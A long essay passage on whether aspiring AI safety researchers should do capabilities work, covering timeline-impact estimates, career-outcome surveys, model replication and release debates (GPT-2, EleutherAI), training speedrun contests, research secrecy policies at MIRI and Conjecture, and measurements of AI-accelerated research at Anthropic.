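According to 307th, the main drawback is that the people who leave are the ones who worry about the risk. If they all stay out of AI research, those who remain will agree that there is no risk, and governments will listen to them. Public warnings about AI get attention because famous AI researchers sign them, and those researchers became famous by publishing the kind of work that students now feel they should avoid. 307th also expected fewer jobs in alignment, since the companies that employ alignment researchers are mostly ones that build AI. The benefit is a slowdown, whose size 307th left readers to estimate.

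One critic thought this argument about credibility was partly backwards, because Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known academics to warn about AI, gained much of their authority from not working at a leading company. The critic added that an alignment field in which nearly everyone's salary depends on building AGI would look less trustworthy. 307th answered that Russell and Bengio had earned their standing by publishing capabilities work, so discouraging such work means that new professors will increasingly be people who don't care about the risk. The critic thought this would take decades to matter, and did not expect to have that long. 307th replied that OpenAI was founded in 2015 and had raised the profile of AI risk by 2022, but conceded that the biggest names in research had all been in the field for much longer.

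307th's argument about professors seems right, but it supports only a few careers. Most doctoral students will not become as prominent as Yoshua Bengio, and a student who starts a doctorate so that their warning will carry authority in twenty years is assuming that AGI is more than twenty years away. Another commenter objected that if many bright people refuse to work on AI capabilities, their refusal is itself evidence of what experts think, and that these people can earn money and respect elsewhere.

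Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, disliked the essay's tone but agreed that many of the drawbacks it describes are real. 307th wants most people to stop thinking about timelines altogether and ask only how they can reduce the risk from AI. Byrnes called this a really bad plan because some actions help safety a lot and shorten timelines by almost nothing, while others do the reverse, and a person who has decided not to think about timelines cannot tell which is which. He makes such decisions case by case, which he finds stressful because he never learns whether he got them right.

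A commenter who agreed with Byrnes suggested a rule that is easier to follow. People early in their careers need to worry less about accidentally advancing capabilities, since they might otherwise never get started, and they should become more careful as they progress. It fits 307th's reasoning about students well. It also gives the doctoral student a reason to review the decision after a few years, when the skills that made it worthwhile also make the student more able to do harm.

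### Estimating one person's effect

307th's "about zero" needs a number. 307th guesses that there would be a 5 to 10% slowdown if a fifth of capabilities researchers left. We can turn that guess into an estimate for one person if we assume that there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and that AGI is ten years away.

A fifth of 10,000 people is 2,000. A 5% delay over ten years is six months, or about 4,380 hours, and a 10% delay is a year, or about 8,770 hours. Dividing both by 2,000 gives an estimate that each researcher who gives up a ten-year career in capabilities delays AGI by roughly 2.2 to 4.4 hours.

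The 10,000 and the ten years are round numbers chosen for the calculation, and none of the inputs is a measurement. The table shows that the answer changes in proportion to each of these two numbers.

| Assumption | Delay from one person leaving |
|---|---|
| 10,000 researchers, AGI in ten years | 2.2 to 4.4 hours |
| 100,000 researchers instead | 13 to 26 minutes |
| 1,000 researchers instead | 22 to 44 hours |
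| AGI in five years instead | 1.1 to 2.2 hours |
| One of the most productive 1,000, if they make 90% of the researchers' contribution | 20 to 39 hours |
| One of the other 9,000, on the same assumption | 15 to 29 minutes |

The last two rows matter most to a student, because research contributions are very unequal. If a tenth of the researchers make nine-tenths of the contribution, AGI is delayed by less than half an hour when a typical researcher leaves, and by about a day or more when a leading one does. Contributions also vary a lot within each group. Someone who finds a new way to train models might bring AGI forward by months. The student will probably not be that person, but even a very small chance of speeding up AGI by months can outweigh the few minutes they would almost certainly contribute otherwise.

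The estimate is also an average over 2,000 departures, whereas a student is deciding about only one. With diminishing returns, the first person to leave matters less than the last. If output rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, 307th's figures imply 1.9 to 3.7 hours for the first person and 2.5 to 5.1 for the two-thousandth. That correction is small compared with the other uncertainties. Replacement could matter much more. If a student turns down a funded place, the university will usually offer it to someone else, and AGI is delayed only to the extent that the second choice is a weaker researcher.

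A small effect can still help or harm, as the third commenter pointed out. Almost nobody speeds up or delays anything important by months, including the solution to alignment, so a person who dismisses every small effect would have no reason to work on alignment either. Even a few hours can matter when the stakes are this high. Suppose each year of delay lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, which is another invented figure. Three hours of delay would then lower it by about 3.4 in a million, or an expected 27,000 lives saved in a world of eight billion people.

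The same reasoning should also apply to the good the student might do. Suppose someone spends one year on capabilities work to learn the skills, then nine years on alignment. At the average rate, the world loses 13 to 26 minutes from the first year. If 300 people work on alignment, the 2023 guess given earlier, one more person working for nine years adds about as much research as the whole field does in eleven days. If the field has grown tenfold since then, the gain is still about a day of the field's research.

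Soares would not accept that exchange, because another researcher may not speed up sequential research at all, while every minute of delay gives that research another minute. Someone less sure of Soares's toy model will probably find the exchange attractive. Either way, it is worthwhile only if the student moves to alignment.

### When someone else would have done it

Much of the case for "about zero" is that others are doing the same work anyway. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, criticized this reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which responded to an argument by Paul Christiano about RLHF. Christiano had written that others would increasingly have developed the technique anyway, and that incidental advances from safety research should be a small part of total progress.

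Conjecture replied that people at the cutting edge often miss things that look obvious afterwards. It gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by asking a model to reason step by step. A small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known, so during that time it was not true that "someone else would have done it". Once the technique was widely known, AI companies began training their models to reason this way.

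The essay also argues that small early gains have large later effects, because progress is roughly exponential until a line of research runs out. It illustrates this with two curves that start close together and move apart. The one that is ahead crosses the line marked as the first lethal AGI considerably sooner.

If AI capability grows exponentially, a one-time improvement that doesn't speed up later growth brings lethal AGI forward by a fixed amount of time. Suppose capability doubles every year and somebody finds a trick that raises it by 1%. Every later level of capability then arrives about five days sooner. The absolute gain in capability keeps growing, but the date of lethal AGI moves by the same five days however long the growth continues. The trick would move the date further only if it also made later growth faster, for instance by attracting investors. A striking public demonstration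 might do that, but a student's Atari program probably would not.

Conjecture also argues that if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, their small accelerations would add up. That is true. By the estimate above, 300 people who each spent ten years on capabilities at the average rate would together bring AGI forward by one to two months. Whether that is a lot depends on how much the world could get done in two months. The total could be much larger if these people were unusually good at capabilities work, as some who moved there from alignment have been.

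Conjecture would also demand much stronger evidence before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of alignment. Investors, journals and the press all reward capabilities work, so people have a strong incentive to find arguments for it. 307th suspected that the alignment community has the opposite bias, because fear makes people doubt uncertain benefits and readily believe in uncertain harms. Both biases are plausible, and a doctoral student could easily have both.

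Neither essay gives a student much reason to avoid a private exercise. Conjecture was writing about "public progress towards AGI", and its demand for overwhelming evidence seems reasonable for a published result that leading companies would copy, but too strict for homework.

### Where people trained for safety end up

307th's essay quotes a warning from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that people who go into AI wanting to help end up, by default, working primarily on capabilities. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly complained that many people plan to build skills in capabilities and switch to safety later, but hardly anyone knows how many ever do. Another commenter there had defended capabilities work as one of the most valuable ways to build skills, at least until people could learn as effectively by doing alignment research directly. Four years later, that commenter conceded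 that the critic had been closer to the truth, but thought they both should first have asked what the two kinds of research were.

The best figures on what work people go on to do come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% said they were working or interning in AI alignment or control, and another 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities".

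MATS first gave that share as 7%, then corrected it because some of the people counted had finished the programme too late for the survey or answered too late for the statistics. Including two late answers from programmes the survey covered would make the share three out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS preferred the lower, corrected figure because other alumni had also answered late, and counting only these two would have been misleading.

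Alumni chose the category themselves and may not all have meant the same thing by it. In the job descriptions MATS published for the three, one was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, which does the first and largest part of training a new model, and another combined pretraining with alignment there. The third worked with "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator. Most people would call pretraining a frontier model capabilities work, but helping start-ups that improve safety is a much less obvious case. Alumni on safety teams at the leading companies generally chose alignment or control, though some also ticked capabilities. Anyone who thinks such teams mainly help their employers sell more capable models would count a higher share of alumni as doing capabilities work.

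Only 46% of the alumni replied, so about 85 did not. Those who had left safety may well have been less willing to answer a survey from a safety programme. If a tenth of the non-respondents worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about 6%. Mowshowitz's warning would hold for this group only if the non-respondents were very different from the respondents.

More recent figures are less informative about capabilities. In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows over four years and said about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. It did not break down the other fifth. MATS also surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses, but the published analysis has no category for capabilities. Combining its cohorts gives about 95% of respondents at a safety organization and about 81% at a frontier laboratory. These percentages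 are hard to interpret because the two groups must overlap heavily and the written conclusions give a lower range for safety organizations. Employment at a frontier laboratory also does not show whether a person makes the models safer or more capable.

ARENA asked its participants only about careers in safety. When its course ended in June 2026, six of the 26 had confirmed full-time positions, all agreed before the course began. Six more were in the middle of a hiring process, eight were applying, five planned to apply later, and one intended to work where AI safety and biosecurity overlap. In an earlier course, ARENA recorded four confirmed offers and 23 people who were applying or planning to. These are mostly intentions, reported on the last day of a course that people had greatly enjoyed, and a follow-up two years later might find different results.

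ARENA chooses applicants partly for how likely they are to pursue safety instead of general AI development, and acknowledges that it teaches skills useful for both. So these programmes' low capabilities shares may result more from whom they admit than from the effect of their training. The programmes also can't take everyone who wants to learn alignment directly. ARENA had 571 applications for its 2026 course and started with 27 participants, while MATS had about 2,200 applicants that summer for roughly 120 offers.

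Most of the people the two programmes turn away will have to learn elsewhere, often in an ordinary doctoral programme or an engineering job. 307th was writing for these students, and the two programmes' surveys don't cover them.

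## Judging the reproduction and release of existing models

Someone who rebuilds a published model to learn machine learning ends up with a working model and sometimes a cheaper way to make one. People tend to use "replication" for three different acts: rebuilding a model to learn from it, releasing the rebuilt model, and publishing a method that makes such models cheaper to build. A person can do any of these without the others.

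Releasing a model here means publishing its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the downloaded copies. A company that keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can monitor how customers use the model and cut off their access.

### A student's copy of GPT-2

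In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version of the model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason. OpenAI knew that some researchers could rebuild the full model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the AI community time to discuss the implications.

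That June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt GPT-2. In his technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he wrote that he had taught himself machine learning in his free time and had never worked with a Transformer before. The project took him about 200 hours and cost only 600 to 800 euros, because Google lent him the computing power for training. He published his code and said he would release the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

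*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post named after Leahy's later essay, quotes an account of what happened next. Leahy had written 11,000 words explaining why he disagreed with OpenAI, arguing among other things that the technology might make people better at dealing with online misinformation. He asked readers to change his mind. Three people from OpenAI talked to him for an hour and did not persuade him. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI persuaded him with an argument that had little to do with GPT-2, which was that somebody will eventually build something truly dangerous and researchers need accepted safety norms before then. Leahy decided that researchers should respect one another's safety concerns even when these turn out to be wrong, and he did not release the model. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2.

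Leahy's copy of GPT-2 turned out to be much weaker than the original. In an *Addendum*, he admitted that he had let his test data mix with his training data and had used measures he did not understand. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his copy scored 109.47 (lower is better). He thought his copy was less dangerous than the small version OpenAI had already published. He still withheld it, because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model and because releasing it would undermine his message.

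One LessWrong commenter called the gesture purely symbolic and pointed out that the model could have helped people without corporate backing to learn. Another thought Leahy should have emailed OpenAI privately instead of issuing a public ultimatum. Someone replied that Shlegeris would not have talked to Leahy if he had only sent a private email, and Shlegeris confirmed this. The LessWrong post praised Leahy for avoiding what Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse: when several people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody, so it may happen even if nearly all the others think it harmful.

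Leahy withheld the full-size model but had already published most of the method. He had released his code, a smaller model that slightly exceeded the largest one OpenAI had released by then, and instructions for building the dataset. He did not disclose the faults he believed he had found in his training setup, which he thought would be easy to fix.

In August, two master's students with no experience of language modeling trained their own model, the same size as the one Leahy had withheld, and put the weights online. Their account, *OpenGPT-2*, argues that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate, and that they weren't. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. So even if Leahy's copy had worked, withholding it would have delayed public access to a model of that size by about two months. Withholding it might still have been worthwhile as a precedent, but the next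 people who could have followed that precedent released their model instead.

### EleutherAI's argument for open models

A year later Leahy was helping to build open models himself. OpenAI had described GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, but offered it only through an online service. In July 2020 volunteers founded EleutherAI to make a public replication. *EleutherAI* (2022) describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Biderman said in a statement to the US Senate that three of the group's models were each the largest open-source language model in the world when they came out. The group released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion weights, in February 2022 and also published its training code, as *EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B release* announced on LessWrong.

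EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* defends the project with three arguments. First, some safety research, especially interpretability, needs the weights of large models, because some abilities worth studying appear only at that size. Second, EleutherAI thought the first transformative AI might be a scaled-up version of the same design, and it wanted researchers with little money to be able to study that design early. Third, it argued that GPT-3 had not caused a catastrophe, so a copy would not end the world either. EleutherAI said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do.

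EleutherAI's second argument is that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 by publishing the paper, which showed that anyone with enough money could build such a model with a fairly simple recipe. Several companies had already done so. EleutherAI also guessed that the most dangerous 1% of users would cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought nobody could keep the technology from them.

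EleutherAI's third argument was that if language models can flood public debate with falsehoods, society needs to study the attacks and develop defences, and keeping the models scarce will do neither. It called the models a "Photoshop for text" and pointed out that nobody had banned Photoshop.

The first two arguments are in tension. If release helps researchers who could not build the model themselves, it must also help any spammers and fraudsters who could not. EleutherAI's way around this depends on its guess about the dangerous 1%, which implies that the people who would do most of the harm could get the model anyway. That seems plausible for governments but much less so for fraudsters. EleutherAI's own progress also counts against the claim that if volunteers can do it, "just about anyone can", since after about twenty months it had a model roughly a ninth of the size of GPT-3.

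The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* had already questioned the comparison with Photoshop in the GPT-2 dispute, and rejected the general assumption that access to AI is good in itself. One difference is that a person has to fake each picture in Photoshop, while a language model can write thousands of messages unattended.

The promised research did happen. In 2022, for example, academic researchers learned to change individual facts stored in the weights of GPT-J, an EleutherAI model, and GPT-2, which OpenAI had released. EleutherAI was right that such work needed open weights, because the researchers could not have made these changes through an online service. It is harder to say whether work like this has made anyone safer.

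### How a copy can matter

None of these models counts as capabilities work under the result test, since someone else already had a better one. They don't count under the purpose test either, because nobody trying to advance the frontier would build a model well behind it. They are more likely to count under the effect test.

Releasing a model gives more people access to its abilities, including ones they can misuse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai publishes. GLM-5.3 used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The questions about releasing a reproduction apply to GLM-5.3 too, even though Z.ai was not copying a particular model, because the release gave everyone abilities close to those that only closed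 companies had controlled a few months earlier.

Rebuilding a model also tends to lower the cost of training it. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, as saying that GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train and that he could now train a slightly better model for about $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years. Most of those savings don't help anyone trying to build AGI, because they don't need another GPT-2, but a method that saves money on a small model may also save it on a large one.

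A project like this also trains people, who use the training in different ways. Leahy started with little more than spare time and went on to co-found a laboratory. He later ran Conjecture, which warned safety researchers against speeding up AI.

The effect on competition is the hardest to judge. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, another open-weight model, can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annual revenue. A company whose customers can switch to a free model has a reason to develop its next model faster, but it also has less money to spend on that work. Nobody seems to know which effect is larger.

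### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research institute, measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and used an index combining many benchmarks to find how long ago the best model overall had been no better than it. The lag averaged four months, compared with about three in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

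The four-month lag depends on a lenient rule. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled data and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring a strictly higher score would make the lag six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

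Epoch thinks it may be understating the gap between open and closed models, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed companies do not always release their best models. *How Far Behind Are Open Models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In October 2026 Epoch put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The newsletter Interconnects puts the lag on Epoch's index at roughly three to seven months since early 2025, but objects that such comparisons test models in a simple standard setup rather than with the coding tools they were trained to use. Four to eight months is probably a fair summary.

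A lag of only four months makes "it already exists" a weaker justification for releasing a model. In 2022 the phrase described a model much smaller than one OpenAI had announced nearly two years before. In 2026 someone could use it to defend releasing a model about as good as the best one anybody had at the start of the year. EleutherAI could point out that people had used GPT-3 for some time and nothing terrible had happened, but four months leaves much less time to find out what harm people can do with a model. Also, a model that exists only on one company's servers is not yet available to anyone that company would refuse.

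A developer can reply that if it holds back, a competitor will release something similar within months. This may be true of each developer individually, but the wait is short because several of them keep releasing models, and the one with the best open model helps determine how long it is. Conjecture's point that small accelerations add up applies better to these developers than it did to students.

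Most people who reproduce a model are far from this position. A student's copy of GPT-2 is much worse than models anyone can already download, so releasing it gives nobody new abilities.

### Racing to rebuild GPT-2

The best borderline case is a public contest to train a GPT-2-class model in less and less time. It started from code by Karpathy that trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, in 45 minutes on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Contestants must reach the same accuracy at predicting web text on the same number of chips. They publish their code, so each can build on the last record.

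| When | Record |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77.34 seconds |

The last of these times comes from a post by Yiping Wang on Backlist's *@ypwang61* page, which credits it to an AI company called Recursive. Karpathy's nanochat project runs a second contest, for matching the full GPT-2. OpenAI's original training run took 168 hours. Karpathy's first entry, in January 2026, took 3.04 hours, and by 14 March the record was 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a site that summarizes code.

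The models are useless by current standards, but the methods contestants used to speed up training are of interest. METR (2026), the group formerly called ARC Evals, classified the 77 records that 36 people had set in the first contest by March 2026. Techniques taken straight from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Adaptations of existing ideas contributed another factor of 3, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. So most of the speedup came from reproducing existing techniques. Invention became more common, though, rising from one of the first 20 records to a third of the later ones. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the 2025 improvements had not appeared anywhere outside the contest's code.

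The one early invention was Muon, which produced the third record. Muon is an optimizer, the part of a training program that determines how the weights change after each batch of text. An ordinary update often pushes a layer's weights hard in a few directions and hardly at all in the others. Muon makes the push about the same size in every direction. It also worked well outside the contest, and METR lists Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 among the large models trained with it. Both belong to the families of open-weight models that now trail the frontier by a few months.

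The contest to train a tiny model quickly is capabilities work under the result test if a faster time counts as a result, but not if only the model's abilities count. It is not capabilities work under the purpose test, since its direct aim is to train a tiny model quickly. The effect test depends on whether the methods carry over to large models, and many do not. METR warns that training a model with 124 million weights is probably very different from training one with 100 billion, and cites research finding that the biggest efficiency gains come from methods whose benefits grow with scale. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* adds that the contest suffers from tricks that work only on its benchmark.

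METR cites two estimates that the efficiency of training GPT-2 has risen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. As a rough upper limit, the contest would have contributed about one year of that kind of progress if everything invented in it carried over to frontier models and nobody else would have thought of it. The true figure is surely much lower, but Muon alone is enough to put it above zero.

The contests may also matter by helping AI systems to do AI research. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned the records into 19 tasks, in which an AI agent gets the previous record's code and has to reproduce the next improvement. A contestant who cuts a second from the record is therefore also adding to a public set of worked examples for automated research. METR found four records credited jointly to an AI agent and a person, none of them a deep improvement. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous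 AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reported that two agents had made about 10,000 training runs on a version of the contest that counts training steps. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

None of this is a reason for most contestants to stay away. Someone who installs a newer software library or adjusts a setting is learning a trade and is very unlikely to affect AGI. Someone with a new optimizer should think harder about entering, and can try it on the contest's second track, which starts from a 350-million-weight model. If the method helps more there than on the small model, it may also help frontier models. Holding the record would require making the idea public.

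### Questions to ask before releasing a reproduction

- How good is the copy? Leahy announced his before he had measured it properly, and might have spared himself most of the dispute. Someone else should check the tests.
- Can people already download the weights of an equally capable model? If so, releasing another adds little. It is not enough that a company sells access to one.
- If the copy would be the best open model of its kind, who gains access, and what could they do with it? Researchers who need the weights may be able to get them under an agreement, without a public release.
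- How soon would somebody else release the same thing? A few weeks is a good reason to think the decision matters little. "Eventually" isn't.
- Has the original been in use long enough for people to discover its dangers?
- Does the release include a training method that would also make larger models cheaper? The developer can publish the weights and leave out the method, or do the opposite.
- What do the people who object say, and have they had time to say it? A developer who waits a month can still release the model afterwards, but one who releases it today can't withdraw it.

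## Judging experiments that are not published

A learner can keep an experiment entirely private, while someone who releases a model without its training method keeps only part of the work private. The commenter who suggested that learners rebuild known results added a rule that the rare learner who finds something important should not publish or discuss it, but put it in a filing cabinet and walk away. The commenter stressed this rule more than the rest of the advice. Following this rule lets people do whatever research teaches them most and worry about an important result only if they find one.

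A learner loses almost nothing by following the advice not to publish, though a doctoral student who always followed it might never graduate. Whether following it makes capabilities work harmless depends on the definition. Under the result test, read literally, an unpublished record still counts. Under the purpose test, secrecy makes no difference, because people can aim at the frontier without telling anyone. Under the effect test, it matters whether the result stays private.

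### How a secret can still bring AGI nearer

Bensinger and Soares don't expect unpublished work to stay private forever, so they still count it as capabilities work, though it may do much less harm. Suppose publishing a training trick would bring AGI five days nearer, and the trick has a one in five chance of leaking if its inventor keeps it secret. Doing the experiment and keeping the trick secret then brings AGI nearer by one day on average, or less if the leak comes late. Secrecy avoids at least four-fifths of the expected harm, but not doing the experiment would avoid all of it.

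For researchers who are unwilling to pause, they call secrecy an even more obvious option, and a less demanding one. They think the field would ideally publish almost no capabilities research, but that each withheld paper helps even if everyone else keeps publishing.

They also ask researchers who withhold a method not to announce that it works. Much of the cost of research comes from failed attempts, and a competitor who knows that a method exists can keep looking with more confidence. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI showed with its o1 model that training a model to reason at length before answering greatly improved its results in mathematics and programming, but it did not publish the method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many of the same tests. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, but o1 had shown that it was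 worth funding.

Someone who means to keep a secret can also leak it without realizing. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, a post about information that its owner thinks would be dangerous if it spread, describes a listener who half-consciously picks a research direction because of what a friend said in confidence. The listener then works out the friend's idea, believes the discovery is independent, and feels free to share it.

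### MIRI keeps its research private by default

In *2018 update our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. The research included a search for new foundations for optimization that people could understand, as an alternative to the methods that train neural networks. MIRI wasn't trying to make the alternative faster than those methods.

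Soares did not know whether MIRI's research would help capabilities if it succeeded. The results might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates a lower and an upper bound on an answer instead of one slightly rounded number. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and Soares thought MIRI should spread results like that as widely as possible. But the results might also resemble probability theory, which can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself but which the inventors of machine learning relied on heavily. Results of that kind might lead others to new capabilities years later. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind a given insight was, and concluded that MIRI should delay releases, perhaps for a very long time.

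His other main reason was psychological. Several MIRI researchers, including Soares, had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose possible effects on capabilities they hadn't yet thought through. When MIRI set up retreats and rooms where everyone knew that ideas would stay private, people said they could think more freely. 307th later had a similar fear about learners, but MIRI's remedy was to let its researchers put off worrying until somebody proposed to publish. The only evidence is reports from MIRI's own staff, but the effect is believable and is probably the best argument for keeping research private.

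Soares expected the policy to cause several problems for MIRI. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, since it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations. It would get less scientific feedback from outsiders, and donors would find it harder to know whether its work deserved support. Keeping secrets also causes social and logistical problems. MIRI planned to work on the recruitment problem and expected to bear most of the others in full. Soares was not very worried about depriving outside researchers of useful ideas, because machine-learning researchers weren't using the theories that MIRI had already published. He did admit that delaying a result would give others less time to build on it and make it more likely that somebody would waste time rediscovering it.

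MIRI kept recruiting at first. *2018 in review* (2019) reported three new research staff since MIRI's 2017 fundraiser and projected that the total would most likely reach six to eight by the end of 2019. In late 2020, MIRI said that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had made limited progress and that it was moving away from them. It later turned mainly to warning the public and governments. Because outsiders never saw most of the work, they can't tell whether secrecy slowed it down, whether the ideas were poor to begin with, or whether publishing any of it would have helped capabilities.

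### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

MIRI described a default but not a procedure. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is a procedure, written for a company that expected some of its alignment work to turn up ways of making AI more capable. An infohazard here means information that could bring AGI nearer if it spread. Every project gets one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it further |
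|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Everyone on the project and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and another alignment organization | Everyone on the project agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing, but nobody can take it back |

The coordinator has access to every secret and private project. In 2022 this was Connor Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 three years earlier. Any new project that could conceivably lead to capabilities progress should start as secret, and where possible staff should share information about it by talking rather than in writing. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including the company's leaders, loses their job.

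Conjecture presumes that code, techniques and theories are hazardous if they help to train networks faster. It also presumes that it is hazardous to let outsiders know that the company uses, or is merely interested in, a public technique, because this might persuade others to look at it. This is stricter than what Bensinger and Soares asked for.

Lists of names are useful because a leak becomes more likely as more people know a secret. If each of 30 employees has an independent 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the probability that nothing leaks is 0.99^30, or 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. With only five people, the corresponding probabilities are 95%, 77% and 59%. Conjecture doesn't say what period these chances cover, though it notes that secrets get harder to keep over time. If the 95% applied to a single year, five people would have a 46% chance of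 keeping a secret for three years.

Conjecture knew that this would deprive it of useful conversation, since it thought that 99% of ideas are not solutions and are valuable only because they help other people think. If someone at a gathering shares a clever idea related to a secret project, an employee is allowed to listen but not to respond, even if the two will never meet again. The policy also describes the emotional strain on staff, most of whom were young immigrants whose friends were largely their co-workers and whose conversation was largely about work. Conjecture worried that people who felt isolated would be more likely to leak, so it considered making sure everyone had some work that wasn't secret, and letting a trusted friend know the rough outline of the work that was.

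A reader complained that Conjecture's policy is mostly about process and that, apart from a short list of examples, it leaves project leaders and the coordinator to judge which ideas are dangerous. The complaint is fair, because "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" covers nearly everything an AI company does, so in practice much depended on Leahy's judgement. Conjecture published the policy partly so that others could hold the company to account, and promised to review it every quarter. But it does not seem to have published any account of how often secrets leaked or how much useful work the secrecy prevented, and without one outsiders cannot tell whether the policy worked.

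### Private results inside a frontier company

Neither MIRI nor Conjecture was training frontier models, so the results they kept private mostly went unused. At a company that does train them, a researcher's colleagues can use a better training method in the next model without anyone outside learning of it. That model then helps with the research on the one after it. Such an experiment counts in full under the effect test, even if the company never publishes it or shares it with competitors, because the people best placed to build AGI still have the result.

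Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. In September, Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. It put more than 90% at a level where Claude at least collaborates, and none at AL5.

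Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The 26% is also a share of the work, so it doesn't show how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, one task after another, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. It could go much faster than that if Claude also speeds up the tasks it only collaborates on, or more slowly if people spend a long time checking its work.

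According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI help made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

An outside estimate from November is higher. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

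These two findings are closer than they look. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old rate without the extra AI help. AI therefore makes the work about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2), which is less than double. But METR also said the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI causing a full doubling. It had read both the public and private versions of the August risk report, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

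Employees who answered informal polls thought the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this very little weight, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because one person's output can rise a lot without the company speeding up as much. METR's estimate has other weaknesses, since its benchmarks measure tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

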